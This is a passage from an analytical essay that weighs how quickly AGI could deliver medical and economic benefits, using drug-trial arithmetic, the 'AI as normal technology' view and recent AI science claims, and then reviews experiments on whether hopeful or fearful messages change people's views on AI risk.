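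These stories are believable, but they don't show that hope caused the inaction. The executives reasonably asked why economic data showed no sign of mass unemployment. If every objection to a frightening forecast counts as aversion, no objection can be a good one. People who ate dinner after a talk about the end of the world may just have been hungry and not known what to do. The idea would be more useful if it predicted something, for instance that the same executives would demand much stronger evidence for a risk than for a benefit of equal size.

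In the Arab News in 2026, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh made the opposite complaint, that discussion of AI leans too heavily towards catastrophe. He agrees that the risks are serious, but he thinks people may be projecting human greed and ambition onto machines that never evolved under scarcity. He suggests that a very high intelligence might be kind, partly because his impression is that the most intelligent people tend to be the kindest. But he says he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence, which makes the claim hard to test. He also says that nobody knows what such an intelligence would be like, which, if true, is no more reason to expect kindness than cruelty.

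In *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, Messer (2026) goes further, claiming that the death of humanity isn't coming, that everyone who says otherwise is selling something, and that "the most magical age in human history" is on its way. Messer turns O'Sullivan's argument about motives against the pessimists. Companies profit from hope, and authors and campaigners can profit from fear, so neither argument is enough to show who is right.

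TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks that negative opinions about AI have consequences and that companies must do much better at explaining the benefits to families. Lehane has an obvious interest in improving public opinion of AI. The article also cites a Pew poll in which only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years.

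Suleyman and Lehane could both be right, because they are describing different people. In Stanford figures reported by the Irish Times, 73 percent of AI experts expect AI to have a good effect on people's jobs, but only 23 percent of the public do. People in boardrooms may need more fear while voters need more information about what AI can do for them. The gap doesn't show which group has better judgement. It also doesn't show that gloomy messages caused the public's view, since the public may be less optimistic because they have noticed that other people will own the machines. Testing the effect of those messages would take experiments on how people respond to hope and fear.

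### Doubting the good and doubting its use

Some of these critics do question whether AGI would bring the promised benefits. Jaiswal says that a lack of intelligence isn't the only reason hunger, war and climate change persist, and that ending them would take cooperation and social change. Amodei partly agrees, since he is much less sure about AI's benefits for peace and poverty than for medicine. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect even the medical benefits to arrive slowly. If they are right, there is less to gain from hurrying than Bostrom assumes in his models. Arguments for caution that depend on a vast future would also be weaker, although an AI catastrophe would still kill people alive today.

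The other objections hold even if the benefits are large. If AI could cure most diseases, it would matter more who owned it, and it would be harder to excuse a company that decided alone how much risk to take on everyone's behalf. A person can therefore believe Amodei's forecasts about medicine and accept nearly everything O'Sullivan says about power. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) likewise argue for accountability without dismissing the danger in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They criticize the extremes of optimism and pessimism and want governments to concentrate on accountability, but they say they take long-term risks seriously.

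O'Sullivan sometimes conflates the two kinds of objection, as when he moves from who benefits from talk of superintelligence to calling future minds "imaginary". The fact that someone benefits from such talk doesn't show that these minds are imaginary. A drug company makes money if patients believe in its drug, but the drug may still work. The company's interest justifies asking for an independent trial.

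## How much of the promised good AI could deliver, and how soon

By late 2026, AI was doing some kinds of work much faster than people could, including writing code, searching genetic databases and proving theorems. It had done far less to deliver the new medicines and higher incomes that people hope will come from that work. Optimists expect these benefits to follow once AI can do the whole job. Sceptics think the remaining obstacles lie in hospitals, companies and laws, where smarter AI would make little difference. Every estimate of the harm from delaying AGI depends on who is right, because people would die as a result of the delay only if AGI would have saved them and nothing simpler could have.

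### When being smarter stops helping

The marginal return to something is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence. For any task, he asks how much being smarter would help, how soon, and what would run short once intelligence was plentiful.

The five limits on his list are the pace of the physical world, missing data, chaos, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Missing data limits particle physicists, for example, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. His examples of working technologies held back by laws or habits include nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.

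In his essay, Amodei expects intelligence to achieve little at first and more later, because a clever enough researcher might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. This explains why he is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of biological progress in one year, yet open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. These guesses are consistent only if each round of experiments has a minimum length but thousands of rounds can run side by side, so that most of the progress comes after the first few years.

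Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. In a footnote quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he accepts that this will probably happen but expects it to matter less than people imagine, because other shortages would soon limit what the smarter AI could do. A reader asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way around those shortages. Nobody can be, but uncertainty about the limits is not enough reason to rely on fast cures.

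Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that many of the bottlenecks in biology are physical, and that a superintelligence might lack the high-quality data it would need to be much use there. Amodei answers that AI could be a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs the robots or people who run them, and invents better instruments. He thinks people are wrong to picture it as a tool for analysing data that somebody else has collected. This is a good answer to the objection about data, but physical bottlenecks would remain, such as the time cells take to grow.

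### Seven years of trials

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three in research and seven in human trials. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, those three years shrink to 0.3, and the drug still takes 7.3 years.

| What changes | Research | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Research ten times as fast | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Research takes no time at all | 0 | 7 | 7 |
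| Trials twice as fast, research as before | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Both improvements | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Research ten times as fast, trials take one year | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

Halving the length of trials, which might not require AI, saves more time than making the research instantaneous. The real figures are similar. OpenAI puts the median time in clinical development at 8.3 years and the whole path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. If everything before the trials went ten times as fast, a drug would still take about nine years to reach approval.

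The industry's history should also worry optimists. OpenAI's document notes that chemists can now make and combine molecules 800 times as efficiently, and that DNA sequencing has improved a billionfold, yet the supply of new treatments hasn't kept pace. Trials even got longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

But the example measures only how long one drug takes. Ten times as many drugs could go through trials at once if there were enough patients and hospitals, so after a slow start, many new treatments might arrive seven years later. A larger share of the drugs might also work. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes the speed of a trial from its chance of success, and accuses Amodei of conflating the two in an interview. About 10 percent of the drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised that to 50 percent,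 the same trials would yield five times as many successful drugs without finishing any sooner.

A higher success rate also saves time when researchers have to learn from one failure before trying again. Three attempts at ten years each take 30 years. If faster research cuts each attempt to 7.3 years, three take about 22, but a drug that works on the first attempt takes only 7.3. AI could therefore help patients more by raising the success rate than by speeding up research.

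### Amodei's answer

Amodei thinks trials are slow mostly because the drugs are weak. An average cancer drug gives patients a few extra months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it helps. Regulators approve very effective treatments faster. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If powerful AI designed drugs that effective, he says, each might take about a year from start to finish.

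The statistics support part of this. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that shifts some measurement by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual spread among patients), researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. If the drug shifts it by a full standard deviation, they need about 16. A trial that small would avoid much of the work of recruitment. Marginal Revolution's *AI Won’t Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) includes a passage from the Asimov critique that illustrates this work with a trial of 1,000 patients at 10 hospitals.

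But a powerful drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in a thousand. They also have to wait for harms that take years to appear. A dying patient might reasonably accept uncertainty that a healthy person taking a preventive drug might not.

In a comment at Asimov Press, a reader who sided with Amodei imagined a drug that made every patient with a chronic disease perfectly healthy within a few months. The reader thought that nobody would insist on fifteen more years of study, and that if regulators did, people would make the drug illegally. This argument is convincing for diseases that patients already have, but it doesn't help much with drugs that prevent disease or slow ageing. The people who take those drugs start out healthy, and it may take decades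 to tell whether they stayed healthy longer than they would have without them.

Ageing matters most here because the very long lives in Bostrom's models depend on slowing it. An adult's yearly chance of dying roughly doubles every eight years of age, so a medicine that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. Amodei forecasts a 150-year lifespan, and adding the required 75 years this way would mean cutting the risk at every age by a factor of more than 600. Curing diseases one at a time is unlikely to do this, so researchers would have to slow ageing itself. Amodei points out that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks the most important need is a reliable biological marker of ageing, one that a drug couldn't improve without also making people healthier. Researchers could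 then test a drug in a year or two. But to confirm that a marker predicts long life, they have to compare it with how long people live, and for a new kind of drug that takes a long time.

Regulators may also shorten trials before the evidence justifies it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) expects companies to press the American drug regulator, the FDA, to accept smaller and shorter trials, and sometimes to waive the ordinary trial of effectiveness. Amodei's argument justifies a short trial when a drug has shown a large effect in patients, but not when an AI has only predicted one, since a drug can look excellent on a computer and still fail in people.

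### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the point about bottlenecks to the whole economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They think its effects will be gradual even if its abilities improve quickly, because people benefit only when they put AI to use.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a new ability, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use it, and finally organizations and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them. The last stage can stall for decades. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor mention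 air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Individuals can also be slow to adopt new products. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them.

Self-improving AI doesn't change their forecast, because hospitals, for example, would still need persuading to reorganize. Their view is surprisingly close to that of Amodei, who also thinks shortages of things other than intelligence would limit a very intelligent machine. But they expect people and machines to take decades to get around those shortages, while Amodei expects it to take years.

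One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a technology can arrive gradually at first and then speed up, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will follow the same path as electricity. The logic is sound, and there is also a reason to expect the later stages to go faster. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but the AI that Amodei describes could use a firm's existing software much as a new employee would, and could help plan how to reorganize the firm. It still couldn't grant itself a medical licence or accept legal responsibility for a mistake.

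Their argument is also weaker for medicine than for offices. Amodei notes that once a drug exists, doctors generally prescribe it and patients take it, while many other inventions are adopted less readily. The main delay in medicine comes before approval, although in poor countries with few clinics it can come from slow adoption.

Harmful uses of AI may not be delayed in the same way. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that an attacker can misuse AI without reorganizing a company first. They conclude that governments should strengthen society's defences, and they mostly oppose restricting what AI companies may release. But someone who agrees that benefits will come slowly, and also fears that dangerous uses will come quickly, has a reason to slow AI development that Kapoor and Narayanan don't share.

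### A drug, an enzyme and 722 proofs

The best medical evidence so far comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* (Kasianov, 2025) describes a trial in which patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they had. Researchers measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. According to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20.3.

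That is a difference of nearly 120 millilitres in a disease that normally only gets worse. But the trial had just 71 patients, split between three dosing schedules and a placebo, or about 18 to a group. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of side effects in every group, including the placebo group. It also reports that the results on quality of life were "largely inconclusive" and that the investigators want longer trials with more varied patients. The trial shows that AI can find a promising drug, but not whether AI finds better drugs than chemists do. The drug still had to go through an ordinary trial, and AI did not remove the need for another. When Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* came out, no drug known to have been discovered by AI had reached the market.

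In September 2026, Anthropic claimed a result closer to the work of Amodei's virtual biologist. It had asked Claude to find new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, a little like the pattern that led scientists to CRISPR. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

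Nobody yet knows what the system does, though. The researchers haven't shown that it can edit genes, and no journal had reviewed the work when it was reported. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called it "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's press release, while the geneticist Aaron Engelhart called the results interesting but preliminary. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic says earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and claims only to have found the pattern beside it.

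Even that may not have been new. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year before. He says they hadn't published it, but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic used those conversations to train later models. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists can't see them, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

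If Anthropic is right, the agents independently repeated in a day what took specialists much longer, which would be impressive even though they weren't first. But if Mestre's suspicion is right, we can learn little from the episode about whether AI can make discoveries. Either way, people still have to find out in a laboratory what the system does, and the agents didn't speed up that step.

Mathematics has no such step, and progress there has been much faster. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. The Next Web reported that one of the most striking, a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, hadn't gone through the standard procedure.

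A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. For proofs that haven't been checked in Lean, human review has become the bottleneck. If a specialist needed a week per manuscript, reading all 722 would take about fourteen years. Amodei's theory predicts this pattern well, since mathematics doesn't require cells, patients or permits. For the same reason, rapid progress in proving theorems is weak evidence that cures will follow at the same pace.

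### More code, but not much more profit

Software is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view because programmers adopted AI early. In work that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads.

The arithmetic for drugs also applies to software. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else. If coding were a little over a third of the work of producing a release, and the rest were deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about, releases would rise by 30 percent. This comparison is rough, since more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding, but it shows how a large improvement in one task can lead to a small improvement in the result.

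In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This fits the view that organizations adapt slowly, but profit is a poor measure of the good AI does. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, leaving profits unchanged. The figure also can't show whether benefits are a few years away or will never come.

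Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan cites a finding that people used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent if AI makes people a quarter more productive during those hours. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Economists at Goldman Sachs had forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over a similar period. In Amodei's "dream scenario", poor economies grow by 20 percent a year, which would make them about six times as large in a decade.

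These forecasts are mostly compatible because they are about different kinds of AI. Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs considered AI that helps with some of the tasks people do now, and both made their estimates before the much more capable systems of 2026. Amodei imagines AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. A sceptic can accept his assumption and still doubt his growth rate. If AI did 80 percent of an economy's work instantly and people did the other 20 percent as slowly as before, output could rise at most fivefold, unless the people AI replaced could help with the remaining work.

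National income also leaves out much of what Amodei promises. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease, for example, might reduce measured output because care homes would close. Slow growth therefore wouldn't prove that AI had done little good.

### Which benefits need superintelligence?

Transformer questions whether curing cancer requires superintelligence. Researchers used specialized AI to find the experimental drug rentosertib. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, can't hold a conversation or take over the world. Amodei treats AlphaFold as an early sign of what powerful AI could do for biology, but it equally shows how much a narrow tool can do.

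The distinction between narrow and general AI isn't always clear. Claude is a general-purpose model, and it was able to search genetic data because it could write code, read papers and plan. But Claude already exists, and scientists could keep using it and other present models during a pause in building more powerful ones. A pause could also exempt specialized tools for biology. It would take away only the medical progress that needs more capable systems than those already available, though people sometimes argue as though it would take away all the medical progress AI might bring.

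The benefits that narrow tools can't deliver could still be large. Narrow tools mostly speed up single steps, while Amodei expects the biggest gains from AI that runs the entire research process and makes the few discoveries each decade on which everything else depends. Slowing human ageing may need many such discoveries, though a new drug against a well-understood infection probably doesn't. The case for superintelligence is therefore strongest for the benefits that are most uncertain and would take longest to test.

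By the earlier arithmetic, if AGI would save everyone who now dies, a year's delay loses as many lives on average as a 0.75 percent chance of killing everybody. If existing AI and ordinary medicine could prevent half of those deaths just as soon, a year without AGI would lose only half as many lives, equivalent to a 0.375 percent risk. A smaller gain in safety would then be enough to justify a pause.

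Slow trials don't reduce the harm of delaying AGI in the same way. If AGI arrives in 2030 and its drugs spend seven years in trials, patients get them in 2037. If AGI arrives a year later, patients get them in 2038, too late for those who die in between. The long wait does change who benefits, since many old people will have died before either date.

A pause in AI development would do patients much less harm only if good drug candidates are already queuing for trials. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and existing AI already supplies 300 good candidates. A smarter AI that raised the supply to 3,000 would then help only by choosing or designing better ones. Governments could use a pause to expand the hospitals' capacity and speed up approvals, and patients might benefit more from that than from an earlier AGI. But if good candidates are scarce, patients need better AI most. Candidates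 that work do seem to be scarce, since about nine in ten drugs still fail in trials.

### Observations that would settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, since they are predicting what happens after people start using AI. Amodei's forecast is also hard to test, because his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would recognize AGI even after somebody had built it. Both sides would have to agree in advance on which event starts that period. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their AI testing project into a warning system that shows when agents have become capable enough to transform particular fields. This might provide a starting date, though they think capability alone won't always be enough.

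The success rate of drugs is a more useful measure. If AI raised it from 10 to 50 percent, researchers could detect the change by comparing about 20 AI-designed drugs with 20 others. Detecting a rise to 20 percent would take about 200 in each group. So if AI raises the success rate as much as Amodei hopes, the evidence should appear fairly quickly, and a long period of unclear results would suggest that he is too optimistic.

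Cancer deaths provide a slower test. Amodei says that death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and that at this pace humanity would eliminate most cancer this century. A century of such progress would leave about 13 percent of the present rate, and the 95 percent reduction he forecasts would take nearly 150 years. To achieve it in ten, the rate would have to fall by about 26 percent every year. That decline would be easy to distinguish from the existing trend, but it might not begin until the first new drugs had finished their trials.

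Claims about discoveries need a different kind of check. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had copied existing work. A fairer test of AI biologists would use discoveries that human scientists had made but never published or typed into a chatbot. Independent researchers could give the agents the same raw data and count how many of those discoveries the agents made.

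In software and business, if releases, downloads and savings for customers begin to catch up with the gains in coding within a few years, organizations are adapting faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In medicine, a drug going from its first human patient to approval in a year or two, without a pandemic to speed up the process, would be especially informative.

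## Whether hope or fear changes what people think and do about AI risk

Arguments about how to describe AI's future often rely on guesses about psychology. Amodei says fear alone won't motivate people. Suleyman thinks elites already look away from bad news, so more hopeful talk might make them complacent. Some critics of AI companies say talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI does now. Researchers have tested parts of these claims, but nobody seems to have tested existential hope itself by showing people a world greatly improved by aligned AGI and measuring whether they then want more or less caution. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other technologies, on warnings about AI, and on climate change.

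### The affect heuristic

People tend to think that the more beneficial a technology is, the less risky it is. But useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, and people seldom put up with one that is dangerous and useless, so among the technologies in use, risk and benefit should tend to rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people see smoking and food additives as risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines and X-rays as beneficial and not very risky. They attribute this to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which a person bases both judgments on her overall feeling about something. If she likes nuclear power, for example, she will tend to think it both useful and safe.

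In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and pesticides. About half had only around five seconds for each rating. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two ratings across students, where −1 means a perfect inverse relation and 0 means no relation. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks the difference was much larger, −0.71 against 0.07. We should expect this if people fall back on their feelings when they have little time to reason, though the groups were small.

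The second experiment is more relevant to persuasion. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text dealt only with risks or only with benefits. After reading about the good safety record of nuclear plants and the federal regulators on site, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't cover benefits, such as how much electricity the plants produce. The change was almost as large. When students read only that a technology was very beneficial, their average rating of its risk also fell, for all three technologies.

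A text changed the rating it was about in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the student's other rating moved the opposite way in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent, and moved the same way in 23 percent. There was no group that read nothing, so some students may have changed their answers only because they were asked twice. Still, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment in two studies with enough people to detect the effect, and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. They add that judgments of risk shifted more readily than judgments of benefit, and that the relationship can depend on a person's mood, even when the mood has nothing to do with the technology.

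### Telling people that both are vast

The affect heuristic is a problem for anyone who believes, as Amodei and Bostrom do, that AI could do both enormous good and enormous harm. Hearing that AI could cure cancer may make people think it is safer, and hearing that it could cause extinction may make them doubt its benefits.

For AI, inferring low risk from large benefits is often backwards. The same ability that would let a system redesign human biology would let it design a pathogen, so evidence that AI can do the first is some evidence that it could do the second. A listener who reasoned from capability would raise their estimates of both the benefits and the risks. But the inference is sometimes reasonable. If a speaker says she expects a wonderful future, she implies that she thinks people will solve alignment, and a listener who trusts her has a reason to worry less. The inference is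 unjustified when she describes only what would happen if AI went well and the listener takes this as a prediction.

Someone who read only Amodei's essay on the benefits, or only his essay on the dangers, was much like the students in Oregon who read a one-sided text. Finucane and colleagues didn't test what happens when people read both sides at once, so their results don't show whether the two effects would cancel out. A speaker might do better to explain that benefit and danger have the same cause, but that is also a guess.

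*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, found that many respondents agreed with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI. Neither kind of belief led directly to support for regulation, which seemed to depend more on trust and on the credibility of institutions. These are correlations, so they don't show what effect making the respondents more hopeful would have.

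### Does doom distract?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has the best direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also rated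 how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. "Significant" means the result was still unlikely to be chance after the researchers corrected for the number of things they tested.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | Not on this scale | +0.25, significant |
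| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | Not on this scale | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7 percent of the scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the results in the other three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. In the February experiment, reading about extinction even made AI seem more capable of causing everyday harm. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

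This is good evidence that individuals aren't distracted, at least for the few minutes after they read a headline, but it is weaker evidence about governments. A participant can give two dangers a high rating without having to choose between them, whereas an agency with forty inspectors can't send all of them to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It leaves open whether a focus on existential risk takes funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from other problems, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

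To show that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, someone would have to establish that it caused money or attention to shift away from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and gives reasons to doubt several of them. One step is that warnings about extinction create hype and attract investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which paid for faster development, and that this made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

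### Hopeful and fearful messages about AI

An experiment on AI and the environment gives some support to the worry about complacency. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative descriptions of AI's environmental effects. The positive descriptions made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation, and more supportive of subsidies to help people adopt AI. That might be complacency, or it might be sensible, since someone who learns that a technology helps the environment has less reason to regulate it on environmental grounds. Existential hope is different, because a listener can accept everything a hopeful speaker says about aligned AGI and still have good reason to want safeguards until it is aligned.

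Hope that a remedy will work may increase support for it. In a survey experiment, about 1,200 Americans read fearful, hopeful or mixed appeals about catastrophic risk from AI. The fearful appeal most increased perceived risk and support for a six-month pause, but the hopeful appeal most increased support for regulation, partly because it persuaded people that regulation could work. This is the best evidence for Amodei's view that people need hope as well as fear. However, the hope in the experiment was that people could avoid the danger. A description of a world without disease doesn't necessarily give people that hope, and might even weaken it if the cures seem inevitable.

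Doubts about remedies for AI risk are common enough to matter. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recorded people worrying that the government would enforce rules incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. People like these may need more convincing that something can be done about AI's dangers than that the dangers exist.

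Frightening arguments can change estimates of risk. In March 2026, 89 people at Harvard answered the same questions before and after an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among newcomers to the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. But these people had chosen to attend, they gave their second answers immediately after the event, and there was no comparison group at a different talk. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93 percent before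 the event, so it could hardly rise.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that warning people about extinction makes them act. They work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI policy. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, covering jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

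Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. Each is plausible, but the test didn't distinguish between them. It also measured only which warnings people preferred, so a message that came last out of six may still persuade people. None of the themes was hopeful, and nobody had to sign or send anything. The campaigners' own focus groups are a reason for caution, because people in them cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected that with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

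### What climate messages changed

We have to turn to climate change for a large comparison of messages that measures real effort as well as opinions. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants tried one intervention each, while a control group read a literary passage. Everyone then reported their belief in climate change, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share climate information on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, searching for certain combinations of digits. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

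Different interventions worked best for different outcomes. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points. Making people feel negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percentage points. No intervention led people to plant more trees than the control group, and several, including the letter and the one that evoked negative emotions, led them to plant fewer.

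The interventions that reduced tree planting also took longest, so some of the fall may have come from people running out of patience before they got to the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the shorter interventions appeared to increase planting, though some of the negative effects remained. A follow-up tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found messages that led people to act, but these did not include telling people their own carbon footprint, which environmental agencies often recommend.

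The negative emotions also reduced support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, even though they made many of the same people more willing to share information. A campaigner who counted shares would conclude that fear works best, but she might conclude that it backfires if she surveyed the doubters about policy. The same could easily happen with AI, where frightening posts spread widely and few people check what readers do next.

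But the comparison with AI is limited. Average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, which left little room to raise it, while views about AGI are probably less settled. An ordinary person can also do more about emissions than about the training of a superintelligence. Nobody in the study read about a wonderful future. The closest interventions were the letter and a message about effective collective action, which raised support for climate policy except among sceptics.

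The affect heuristic suggests a bigger difference between climate change and AI. Someone who imagines a green and prosperous future has no reason to feel better about carbon dioxide. But AI is both the source of the danger and the technology that would bring the good future, so warm feelings about that future may make people feel better about AI itself, when they need to be careful with it. A hopeful message that worked for climate change could therefore fail when adapted for AI.

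### What Americans expect from AI

Many Americans already expect both great benefits and serious harm from AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

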